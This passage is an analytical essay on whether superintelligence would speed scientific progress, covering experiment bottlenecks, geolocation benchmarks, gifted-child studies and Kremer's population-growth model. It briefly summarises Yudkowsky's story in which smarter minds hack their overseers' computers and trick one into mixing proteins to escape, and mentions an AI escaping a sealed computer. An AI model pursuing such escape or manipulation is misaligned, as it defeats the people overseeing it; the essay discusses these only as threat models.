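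The tenfold ceiling comes from the assumptions too. It is 1/0.1, and it would be 100 if ordinary scientists were rated 0.01. It also requires a fixed pool of hypotheses and fixed test times. Even the best mind in the model can't think of a hypothesis outside the pool or invent a quicker test, although new instruments have often let scientists test faster. Luuk acknowledges that the fixed test time is the model's strongest assumption, and replies that a new method needs testing as well. But researchers only have to test the method once, and it then saves time on every later test. Luuk also points out that the model overestimates intelligence in another respect, since a scientist who always knew which hypothesis would succeed would hardly need to test it.

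### Fewer, smaller and simultaneous experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, covers much of what Luuk's model leaves out. It argues that a more intelligent researcher could run experiments faster, learn more from each one, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones.

It suggests, for example, that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. This is true in at least one well-known case. Suppose one of a thousand blood samples contains a virus. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. The tester can instead number the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains a drop from every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop from every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture tests positive, the corresponding digit of the infected sample's number is 1,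 and otherwise it is 0. This takes ten tests, which can all run at the same time. The method works because the tester knows that exactly one sample is infected and that mixing does not spoil the test. A researcher who has no idea what causes a disease cannot use it, because they have no list of possible causes to number.

Smaller experiments can be quicker. *Think Twice* proposes dropping a diamond grain inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall from the tower takes more than three seconds, while a fall of one millimetre takes about a seventieth of a second. This shortcut depends on gravity acting the same way on small things as on large ones. Shrinking an experiment doesn't speed up every process, since a human cell in culture divides about once a day however small the dish.

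The reply's example of running many experiments at once is a machine that carries out 1,536 chemical tests simultaneously, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. Luuk objects that this often produces more answers without producing any one answer sooner. Running more tests also covers very little of a large search. Luuk cites an estimate of about 10^33 possible drug-like molecules. A billion of these machines, each running a million rounds, would test one in every 650 trillion of them, so someone or something would still have to decide which ones to test.

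Simulation can replace an experiment when scientists know the relevant laws well enough. *Think Twice* notes that engineers now design large bridges mainly by calculation, because they have already tested the physics. One of Kelly's readers similarly wrote that an experiment on a digital twin, a detailed computer model of a real object or system, *is* thinking. Kelly answers that someone must check each model against the real thing, at the real thing's speed. *Think Twice* accepts the need for checking but expects it to get rarer as the models improve. This has happened with bridges but has hardly begun with living cells. A commenter on *Think Twice* expected the slowest parts of science to hold back the others, and thought particle colliders the best example because they have improved far more slowly than computer chips.

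The reply's historical evidence is weaker. Its author guesses that innovation ran three or four times as fast during the Second World War as before it, and lists radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons among the results. But the first jet aircraft flew a few days before the war began, and Britain already had working radar stations by then. Kelly could just as well cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because most of its money went to producing materials. The plants that made the uranium and plutonium received more than 80 per cent, and the laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, about 4 per cent.

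### Learning more from existing data

Some discoveries need no new experiment because the necessary facts are already available. *Think Twice* points to inventions that came surprisingly late. Ancient people had cloth, rope and fire, but the first famous hot-air balloon flight was in 1783. The oldest known lenses are about 2,700 years old, and microscopes only about 400. These cases are good evidence that thought is sometimes all that's missing, but they can't show how often, because the author chose cases where everything else seemed to be ready.

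Protein folding is a more recent example, and it counts slightly against Kelly, who had ridiculed the idea that an AI could solve it in hours. In 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months or years for a single protein. Amodei treats this as a proof of principle. AlphaFold made many later experiments unnecessary, but DeepMind had trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that other scientists had determined by experiment over half a century.

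*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, makes the boldest claim about existing data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a picture from another universe. The first picture ends after about four million bits, and the next arrives ten years later. From a handful of these pictures, physicists work out how many dimensions the other universe has and how objects move in it. The senders are slow and not very bright. They stand for us, and the humans in the story stand for an AI. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame.

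Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But twenty well-chosen bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million, and 110 would pick one molecule out of 10^33. He is right that people who hear of a limit tend to assume it is close. However, although a webcam frame contains millions of bits, almost none of them are relevant to any particular question.

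Einstein's and Newton's predictions for the apple's fall differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. A superintelligence could think of general relativity, as Yudkowsky says, but the video would give it no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's. Luuk answers such claims with the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012.

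Commenters on Overcoming Bias, the blog that first carried the story, raised other objections. One pointed out that Einstein's mind had developed in a rich world rather than on a few signals. Another doubted that any mind could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, since any alien species could have filmed the same thing. The first objection also applies to an example in *Think Twice*, where half of the people in a study recognised Napoleon from a picture of 42 pixels. They could do so because they already knew what he looked like. But these objections matter less for actual AI systems, which have already learned from a large part of everything people have written.

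A commenter in *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* thought that real machines made the story somewhat more believable. One was a program from Cornell University that found laws of motion in recordings of swinging pendulums. Another was Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes but had to grow the yeast to test them.

Even Yudkowsky's physicists need new observations. They are divided between two theories for ten years, until the second picture rules one out and the third forces a major revision of the other. When humanity acts, it reads the senders' own physics papers, breaks into their computers, orders the equivalent of proteins from their laboratories and tricks one of the senders into mixing the vials. The plan takes three of the senders' days, which gives the humans half a billion years to think.

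## The view that greater ability achieves what looks impossible

The senders in Yudkowsky's story lose to a plan that never occurs to them. Many people who expect a great deal from superintelligence think that less able minds usually lose to more able ones in this way. Scott Alexander, in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a chimpanzee that climbs a tree to escape humans. It feels safe because it cannot foresee arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Few of the things that people call magic are physically impossible, so someone who says an AI could never escape from a sealed computer may only have shown that they can't think of a way out.

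Yudkowsky goes further in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that a less able mind may fail to recognise a solution even when it sees one. Someone in 1517 could study the complete design of an air conditioner without realising that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure.

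Alexander also gives the sceptics' answer that the step from chimpanzee to human may have been a one-time gain. People cannot build starships, but they can imagine them, and a starship built by someone much smarter would not baffle us. There may be little left that we cannot imagine. The chimpanzee argument shows that failing to think of a method is weak evidence that none exists. But it gives no reason to believe there is one, and most things a chimpanzee can't rule out are things that humans can't do either.

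### Five people with extraordinary skills

Expertium looks for evidence in what some people can already do. The first example in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* is Trevor Rainbolt, who makes videos of himself playing GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where in the world a Google Street View image was taken. In one video he identifies Indonesia from a picture of plain blue sky and Jordan from its pavement. He can also name the country after seeing a photograph for a tenth of a second.

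One reader objected that the video shows only Rainbolt's best moments, that dozens of players are better, and that Rainbolt himself mostly credits practice. Alexander looked into the sky pictures for *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* and found that Rainbolt calls one of these guesses basically luck and says he could never explain how he got another. Luck could explain a good deal. If one sky picture in fifty came from Indonesia, a player who always answered "Indonesia" would be right about twice in every hundred tries, and a highlights video would show only the correct guesses.

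The chess champion Magnus Carlsen has played ten opponents at once while blindfolded, and can memorise a whole board in two seconds. A reader replied that all strong players keep positions in their heads when they think ahead, so playing blindfolded takes less extra skill than people assume. Expertium mentions that the board Carlsen memorised came from a famous game, which matters because chess masters lose most of their advantage in memory tests when the pieces are placed randomly.

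Using only a telephone, FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender. But as one reader noted, surrendering is often the best choice for surrounded hostage-takers, because American police will not let them trade hostages for escape. Voss got frightened men to act in their own interest, which is presumably easier than getting them to act against it.

Expertium's other two examples are Stephen Wiltshire's drawing of New York and El Chapo's drug empire. One commenter suggested the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev as an example for readers who attribute El Chapo's success to money. Nechayev won over his prison guards with propaganda and made contact through them with a terrorist group outside. He stayed in prison only because the group was planning to assassinate the tsar and an escape would have interfered with the plan.

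Most of these examples involve one extreme skill in one field. Another commenter thought the real danger was a system that had all such skills at once, like a superhero who can copy the ability of anyone he sees. A sceptic answered that the post gives no reason to expect this, and asked for examples of very smart people who had acquired several such abilities. Expertium replied that language models already have at least above-average knowledge of many fields, and predicted that their first "magical" ability would be working out where photographs were taken.

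### Guessing where a photograph was taken

Alexander tested this ability in May 2025. The journalist Kelsey Piper had reported that o3, then OpenAI's latest model, identified the exact Californian beach in one of her photographs from little more than sand, waves and a kite. Alexander gave o3 Piper's long prompt, in which she tells the model to list what is visible before interpreting it and to compare five candidate regions. His first picture came from Street View. The others were his own old photographs, which he had never put online. He took screenshots of them to remove hidden location data, and mirrored every picture to make it harder to match.

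| Picture | True place | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, empty plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| Student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, offered only as a typical example |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest of the US |
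| Close-up of brown water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges in India |
| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The Mekong was o3's fourth choice. When Alexander added that the picture was from 2008, o3 made the Mekong its first choice, but picked a spot more than a thousand miles away.

Alexander wrote that, at first, watching o3 made him feel like the chimpanzee looking at the helicopter. He later felt slightly calmer, because o3 seemed to rely on clues people can understand, such as plants, rocks and the colour of the sky, and it failed when a picture had too few of them.

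His readers' results were more mixed. When one of them tried ten photographs, o3 placed four within about three kilometres and missed the other six by between 230 and 10,500 kilometres, in one case mistaking central Illinois for Japan. This reader noticed that o3 did best at tourist destinations, which people photograph constantly. The pattern also fits Piper's beach, Alexander's trekking route in Nepal, and o3's failures with another reader's pictures of streets in Siberia. So o3's seemingly magical ability probably depended heavily on how many pictures of a place it had seen in training, and therefore on data as well as intelligence.

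Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, also played five rounds against o3. According to Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (2025), o3 won narrowly on points, although Patterson's guess was closer in three rounds.

Progress since then has been uneven. In August 2025, the investigative group Bellingcat tested 24 models on its own holiday photographs and published the results in *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Google's AI Mode did best, while OpenAI's new GPT-5 did considerably worse than the company's older o4-mini-high. Two months later, *Where on Earth?* (2025) compared 13 models. The best averaged 56 per cent accuracy, and some models scored up to 42.7 per cent higher in certain regions than in others.

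Experts still have a small lead over the best models at working out where a picture was taken. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with three top GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion. The players named the right country for 90 to 97 per cent of locations, and the best model for 91 per cent. The models were much worse at explaining their answers. They tended to decide on a place first and then justify it, sometimes with details that were not in the picture. Leading models did beat less practised players in *GeoAgent* (2026), where six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience played 380 rounds.

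The most demanding test used 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world finals. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, gave them to 23 models, though not to the newest ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, equivalent to an error of about 207 kilometres. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or about 70 kilometres. When the researchers stopped Claude from moving along the street, its score rose to 4,646, or about 110 kilometres. The comparison is rough because the players had one minute and a map, the models had up to forty steps and no map, and using the better of two human guesses raises the human average.

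General-purpose models have therefore come close to the best people at a skill that looks like magic to everyone else, which largely bears out Expertium's prediction. But the game is a poor test of whether a far greater mind could do what seems impossible even to the best people. The finalists already score more than 95 per cent of the maximum, so such a mind could score only slightly higher. And a close-up of grass may not contain enough information for any mind to work out where it was taken.

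### Chollet's case that intelligence depends on its situation

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, argued more generally against such expectations in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He holds that a mind is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He suggests that a human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and notes that children who grow up without human company never acquire normal language. Chollet writes that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape", and he expects that a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve about as much today as a smart person.

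His evidence is the careers of people with very high IQs. He argues that if the brain were the bottleneck, these people would solve problems everyone else thought unsolvable and take over the world. They don't, so he concludes that the bottleneck is our environment.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that people who changed history rarely did it by intelligence alone, and cited William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy whose adult life was obscure. But he thought that simulating a larger and faster population of average people would still speed up science.

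In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings but denies that it must need a lot. He asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body. His main example is Go. Human players learn from masters and from a large store of recorded games, just as Chollet's theory predicts, yet in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself from nothing in three days and surpassed every human player. The example refutes the idea that a mind can never get far without a culture to learn from. But AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games against itself in those three days, and few real problems allow anyone to run millions of perfect experiments at almost no cost.

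Yudkowsky also asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast but had to use ordinary computers. If the environment were the only bottleneck, progress would not speed up at all, but he suggests it might speed up fifty times. By Amdahl's law, that means about 2 per cent of the work cannot go faster, so even his estimate includes a bottleneck that removes 95 per cent of the possible gain. Chollet's position would require the share of work that cannot go faster to be close to 100 per cent, which is very hard to believe when the work is largely thinking and programming.

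### What became of very gifted children

Psychologists have followed people with exceptional test scores for decades, so there is good evidence about Chollet's claim that such people achieve nothing out of proportion. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gave American 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance test for students about four years older, because an easier test would not separate the best from the very good. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reviews the results. Among more than 2,300 participants in the top 1 per cent, those in the highest quarter were more likely than those in the lowest quarter to have achievements such as doctorates, patents and scientific publications more than 25 years later. It concludes that there is no threshold above which more ability stops helping.

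The study also followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Of these, 44 per cent earned a doctorate, compared with less than 2 per cent of the general population, and 15 per cent held a patent, compared with 1 per cent. In a similar sample of 259 people from a programme at Duke University, 37 per cent earned a doctorate and 9 per cent held a patent. One person held 43 patents, and another had argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court.

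*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* covers a larger and less select group of 1,037 males and 613 females who had been in the top 1 per cent in mathematical reasoning. About four decades later, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university and 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. These rates are far above average, but most of the group held neither kind of position.

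At the very top, the differences are larger. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang found that medallists at the International Science Olympiads, about a thousand teenagers a year, go on to win 10 per cent of the world's most prestigious science prizes. With roughly 130 million births a year, that is more than ten thousand times an average person's share. Most people never get the chance to become scientists, though, so the fairer comparison is with graduates of top universities. The medallists outperform them by a factor of twenty. Chollet's claim that exceptional people don't solve major problems is wrong if he means they are no more likely than others to do so.

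People's circumstances also matter a great deal. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) compared participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad who had shown equal talent. Those from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than those from rich countries. The American studies may also overstate the effect of ability, since many gifted children have educated parents who can pay for good schools.

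Evidence about income is more divided. Fortune (2023) reported on a study led by Marc Keuschnigg that covered 59,387 Swedish men. Better-paid men had scored higher on a test of cognitive ability, but only up to wages of about 600,000 kronor ($57,300) a year. Above that, the average score levelled off, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports instead that the relation between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top. A high salary is a poor measure of ability, since it also reflects family connections, luck and a preference for well-paid work.

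### Differences within one species

Yudkowsky's main objection to using such evidence is that people differ very little, like cars of the same model with slightly different ornaments. If a complex new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for evolution to build up the ability. Complex abilities must therefore be common to nearly everyone, and Einstein cannot have had a mental organ that other people lack.

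A survey of commuters who all drive that model would find that traffic explains nearly all the differences in their travel times and engines almost none. This would be true, but nobody could use it to work out how long the journey takes by helicopter. Similarly, studies of gifted people can show how much a small difference in ability matters among humans, but not what a much larger one would do, or whether it would help at all. Expertium's argument has an advantage over Chollet's here, because anything a human has done must be possible, but a feat may still be possible even if no human has achieved it.

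The human range may not be so narrow. On his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander discusses evidence collected by the researcher Katja Grace that chess programs took about fifty years to progress from beating the worst human players to beating the best. If the human range were tiny, they should have crossed it quickly. Alexander adds that brain volumes in a sample of 46 men ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The spread among the men was nearly as large as the gap between the smallest man's brain and the largest chimpanzee's. However, brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence.

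Grace suggests that harmful mutations cause much of the variation among people. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't show how hard it would be to design a better one. If she is right, even a wide human range could be little evidence of what lies above it.

### How much of human power comes from culture

The other half of Yudkowsky's case compares humans with chimpanzees, which share about 95 per cent of our genetic material and have brains about a third the size of ours, yet have never come close to building a rocket. Anyone who argues that minds cannot gain much power by becoming more intelligent has to explain why humans did. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument while accepting that intelligence is not a single quantity and that its gains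 can be limited by bottlenecks.

But no single person could build a rocket either. Thousands of people built the ones that went to the Moon, using metals, mathematics and fuels that earlier generations had developed. Humans have had brains about as large as ours for at least 200,000 years, and for most of that time their best tools were made of stone and wood. An observer 100,000 years ago would have seen that humans hunted better than chimpanzees and could use fire, but would have had little reason to expect a Moon landing. Nearly all of the present gap in power between humans and chimpanzees opened later, with hardly any change in the brain. Yudkowsky's comparison of 1517 with 2017 has the same weakness, because the people who could not have understood an air conditioner were as intelligent as we are but lacked five centuries of other people's discoveries.

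An experiment from 2007 fits this explanation. Esther Herrmann and other psychologists gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. Both groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause. The children did far better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else.

Yet chimpanzees have had just as long to build a culture and have produced only a few simple traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones. Learning from others and improving on what they did is itself a mental ability. The comparison therefore shows that a fairly small change in the brain can make an enormous difference in power when millions of individuals pass on what they learn over thousands of years. It does not show what one superior mind could do in a year, which is usually what worries people who fear a sudden change.

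Yudkowsky concludes that human minds combine badly because speech connects them so slowly. His evidence is a 1999 game in which the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum with the help of four strong players. The game is limited evidence, because Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's chess, and he later admitted to reading his opponents' forum while they played.

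## Whether adding people has sped up progress

If humans owe most of their power to what millions of people discovered and passed on, a larger population should make discoveries faster. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and tested it against a million years of population estimates. His results are some of the best-known evidence that the number of minds affects the pace of discovery.

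### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer's model is a loop with three steps: people have ideas, ideas raise the food supply, and more food allows more people.

He assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something whatever the population, so ten times as many people have ten times as many ideas. Unlike food or tools, an idea can also be used by any number of people at once. Two farmers cannot use the same plough at the same time, but every farmer in the world can copy its design. A larger population therefore has more inventors, and nobody gets a smaller share of each invention.

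Better technology raises income, which for most of history largely meant food. Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that well-fed populations grow until crowding on the land brings income back to where it started. If A is the level of technology and P the population, income per person is

y = A / P^s

where s is land's share of production, which measures how much crowding hurts. With s = 1/3, technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people at the old income.

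Since ideas come from people, technology grows at a rate of g · P, where g is the inventiveness of each person. Population then grows at a rate of (g/s) · P. Writing a for g/s gives

dP/dt = a · P²

Growth here is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. The formula therefore reaches infinity at a finite date.

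The model applies to groups of people who can learn from each other, not to individual countries. Kremer points out that Belgium got rich because it had the skills and institutions to use technology that was mostly invented elsewhere.

### A million years of population estimates

Kremer checked whether the population growth rate had risen in proportion to population. He used estimates from 1,000,000 BC to 1990, mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and fitted a straight line relating growth rate to population. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. The line accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates and passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires.

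The table compares this line with some of the estimates and with the projection for 2026.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year from then on | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 2026 | 8,300 | 0.8% | 4.3% |

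In these rows, the line matches the growth rate to within a factor of roughly two until 1980, while the rate rises several hundredfold. It doesn't fit some bad centuries, such as those of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Leaving out the data from before 200 BC hardly changes the slope.

However, the older estimates are very weak. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Other datasets provide less independent confirmation than they seem to, because they share sources. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economist Angus Maddison's widely used figures draw heavily on the same 1978 atlas for the years before 1500.

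Garfinkel thinks that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. He fitted a more flexible formula than Kremer's, in which the growth rate is proportional to P^c, to the estimates up to 1700. Kremer's model requires c = 1, while c = 0 means exponential growth. The estimates were consistent with values of c from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth and excludes Kremer's model. But he added that the data were too poor to support this result either.

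In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one commenter argued that rough figures are enough to show some acceleration in population growth. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. The estimates Kremer used imply a factor of about 40. The commenter admitted that the argument depends heavily on the figure for AD 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the factor is about 100 instead of 13,000, which is much harder to rule out.

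David Roodman, who has built his own model of long-run growth, replied that the exponent need not be 1. He estimates about 0.55 for world production since 10,000 BC, and any value above zero still gives hyperbolic growth. But the economy in 1820 was somewhat larger than his model predicted when fitted to data up to 1700, so he takes seriously the idea that growth came in jumps. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, considers the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with steady acceleration. That seems fair, since growth was much faster in 1960 than in ancient times, but the estimates cannot show whether it followed population throughout.

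### Regions that the sea cut off

Kremer's other test depends much less on ancient population estimates. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between several regions of the world. Kremer assumes that people in these regions started with similar technology, and that larger regions had more people. If more people have more ideas, the largest region should have had the most advanced technology when Columbus restored contact, and the smallest region the least advanced.

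| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | Printing, guns, ocean-going ships |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.07 | No boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone tools |

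The order matches the model's prediction. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four regions falling in this order would be one in 24. A fifth region, tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania, lost its last inhabitants about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Including it lowers the chance to one in 120.

These odds treat every order as equally likely, but the regions differed in more than size. Europe and Asia had horses and cattle to tame, for example, and much of Australia is desert. The model also predicts the order of the regions better than their population densities. When Kremer set it to match the density of the Old World, it predicted a density for the Americas that was about a sixth of the estimated one.

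A larger population invents more and is also less likely to lose the skills it has. If only a few people know a craft, it can disappear when they die without teaching it to anyone. This may have happened in Tasmania, where archaeologists have found that people once made bone tools and later lost the ability.

### Why richer families broke the pattern

In 1960, the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were joking, as Roodman's report for Open Philanthropy mentions. The date passed last month, and population growth has been slowing since the 1960s.

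Kremer explains this by dropping the assumption that population adjusts to income immediately. Parents can only raise so many children, however much food there is. As technology improved faster and faster, births could no longer keep up, so income per person rose. Above a certain income, people started to have fewer children. Economists have suggested several reasons: when wages were high, parents, especially mothers, gave up more income to spend time raising children; parents had more education; and families changed how they supported each other across generations.

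Invention therefore continued, but it made people richer instead of more numerous. In Kremer's account, population growth slowed because invention had been so successful. The slowdown is not evidence that additional people had stopped contributing ideas.

The loop could never have reached infinity at a finite date anyway. Ord shows that this would require each turn of the loop to take less and less time, but people still take about two decades to grow up.

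### An equation for the growth of ideas

Kremer's simple model has another problem. If technology grows in proportion to the number of people, its growth rate should have more than doubled between 1950 and 1990, as world population did. In the rich countries, it stayed level or fell. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that allows for this:

dA/dt = d · L^m · A^(1−b)

- A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make an economy, and dA/dt is how fast it increases.
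- L is the number of researchers.
- d is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- m measures how well their efforts add up. If m is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. If b is 0 and m is 1, the equation is Kremer's simple version.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

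G = d · L^m / A^b

Suppose the number of researchers grows by n per cent a year. The top of the fraction then grows by m · n per cent and the bottom by b · G per cent. If the top grows faster, G rises, which makes the bottom grow faster too. If the bottom grows faster, G falls. Growth settles where the two are equal, so

G = m · n / b

Kremer estimated that m = 1.2 and b = 0.6. With these values, if research grows in line with a population that increases by 1 per cent a year, ideas grow by 1.2 × 1 / 0.6 = 2 per cent a year. Kremer chose the values to give 2 per cent and to match the long-run population record, so the result is not independent evidence for the equation. An m above 1 means that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, which many economists doubt.

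Under the formula, if population growth slows to 0.5 per cent a year, the growth of ideas eventually falls to 1 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, discovery continues but each year's percentage gain gets smaller. In that case, with b = 0.6, growth that starts at 2 per cent a year falls to about 0.9 per cent after a century.

For a while, research can grow faster than population. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that the United States has grown faster than its long-run rate for more than fifty years because people got more education, fewer of them worked in jobs that wasted their talents, and a larger share of the world's effort went into research. Population growth accounts for only about 20 per cent of US growth since 1950, according to a summary of Jones's work. The other sources cannot last indefinitely. For example, the share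 of people who do research cannot exceed 100 per cent. Jones therefore thinks that growth could slow markedly. It could also speed up if more talented people in China and India, and more women everywhere, get the chance to do research, or if AI adds to the research workforce without more births.

### How much research each gain now takes

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate in a field by the number of researchers working on it. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. For medicine, they compared years of life saved with the number of publications or clinical trials. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) reports their figures for drugs.

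| Field | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | Since the 1930s | 23 | 41 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14 | 4.8 |
| 469 US firms, by sales | Three decades | 3.8 | 9.2 |

For the whole economy, research productivity halves about every 13 years. Growth has stayed fairly steady only because research effort has kept increasing.

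There are exceptions. In cancer research, productivity rose until the mid-1980s, then fell. Matt Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, notes that cotton and wheat yields grew steadily for long periods without more research. But he also reports declines among German firms similar to the American ones, and larger declines among Chinese firms.

Clancy accepts that researchers now pursue goals these measures miss, such as making crops survive drought, but he doubts that this explains much of the fall in measured productivity. For corn research to be as productive as ever, the share of it aimed at higher yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 per cent.

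A more serious complication is that these figures measure percentage growth. Clancy imagines cooks who invent one recipe a year. With 10 recipes in the book, that is 10 per cent growth, and with 100 it is 1 per cent, although the cooks are as inventive as before. In the extreme case of chips, doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each researcher therefore added more than 100,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. Clancy replies that people care about percentages because they are used to steady percentage growth. That is true of living standards, but ideas can become "harder to find" in percentage terms without researchers achieving less.

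The figures also give rough values of b, if we assume m = 1. Chip density grew by 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent, so b is about 6.8/35 = 0.19. For the whole US economy, research productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year while technology improved by somewhat less than 2 per cent, so b is about 3. Kremer's value is 0.6. The three numbers measure different things over different periods, but additional researchers can achieve far more if b is 0.6 than if it is 3.

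### Growth as the work of a whole society

The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, thinks that the rate of economic growth may already have peaked. The world economy grew by about 6 per cent a year in the mid-1960s and about 3 per cent in recent years, although it doubled three times in between. Earlier in history, three doublings had normally led to faster growth.

Elsewhere, Vinding contrasts two models of where growth comes from. In the first, individual mental ability is by far the most important driver and bottleneck, so machines that surpass people at enough mental tasks would cause growth to explode. In the second, growth comes from a whole society's tools and cooperation. Scientific instruments, mines, engines, telephones, computers and people all depend on each other, and existing tools already help to build better ones. Minds are one necessary part among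 many, so growth would probably continue on its present trends even if machines surpassed them.

Vinding favours the second model, partly because, as George3d6 argues, brains have hardly changed since ancient times. Computers have also been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet growth has slowed.

The isolated regions Kremer studied support part of the second model, since a few thousand Tasmanians could learn only from each other. But the regions also suggest that adding many minds to the network can speed up its growth.

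The slowdown is weaker evidence for the second model than Vinding suggests, because Jones's equation also predicts a slowdown. Slower population growth directly reduces the growth of the workforce, and later reduces the supply of new researchers. If a shortage of people is partly responsible, AI systems that do research could help. The example of computers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if mental work were the only bottleneck, a machine that only does arithmetic would speed up research only slightly, by Amdahl's law, because the rest of the work would still happen at human speed.

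### Seven billion people or seventy billion

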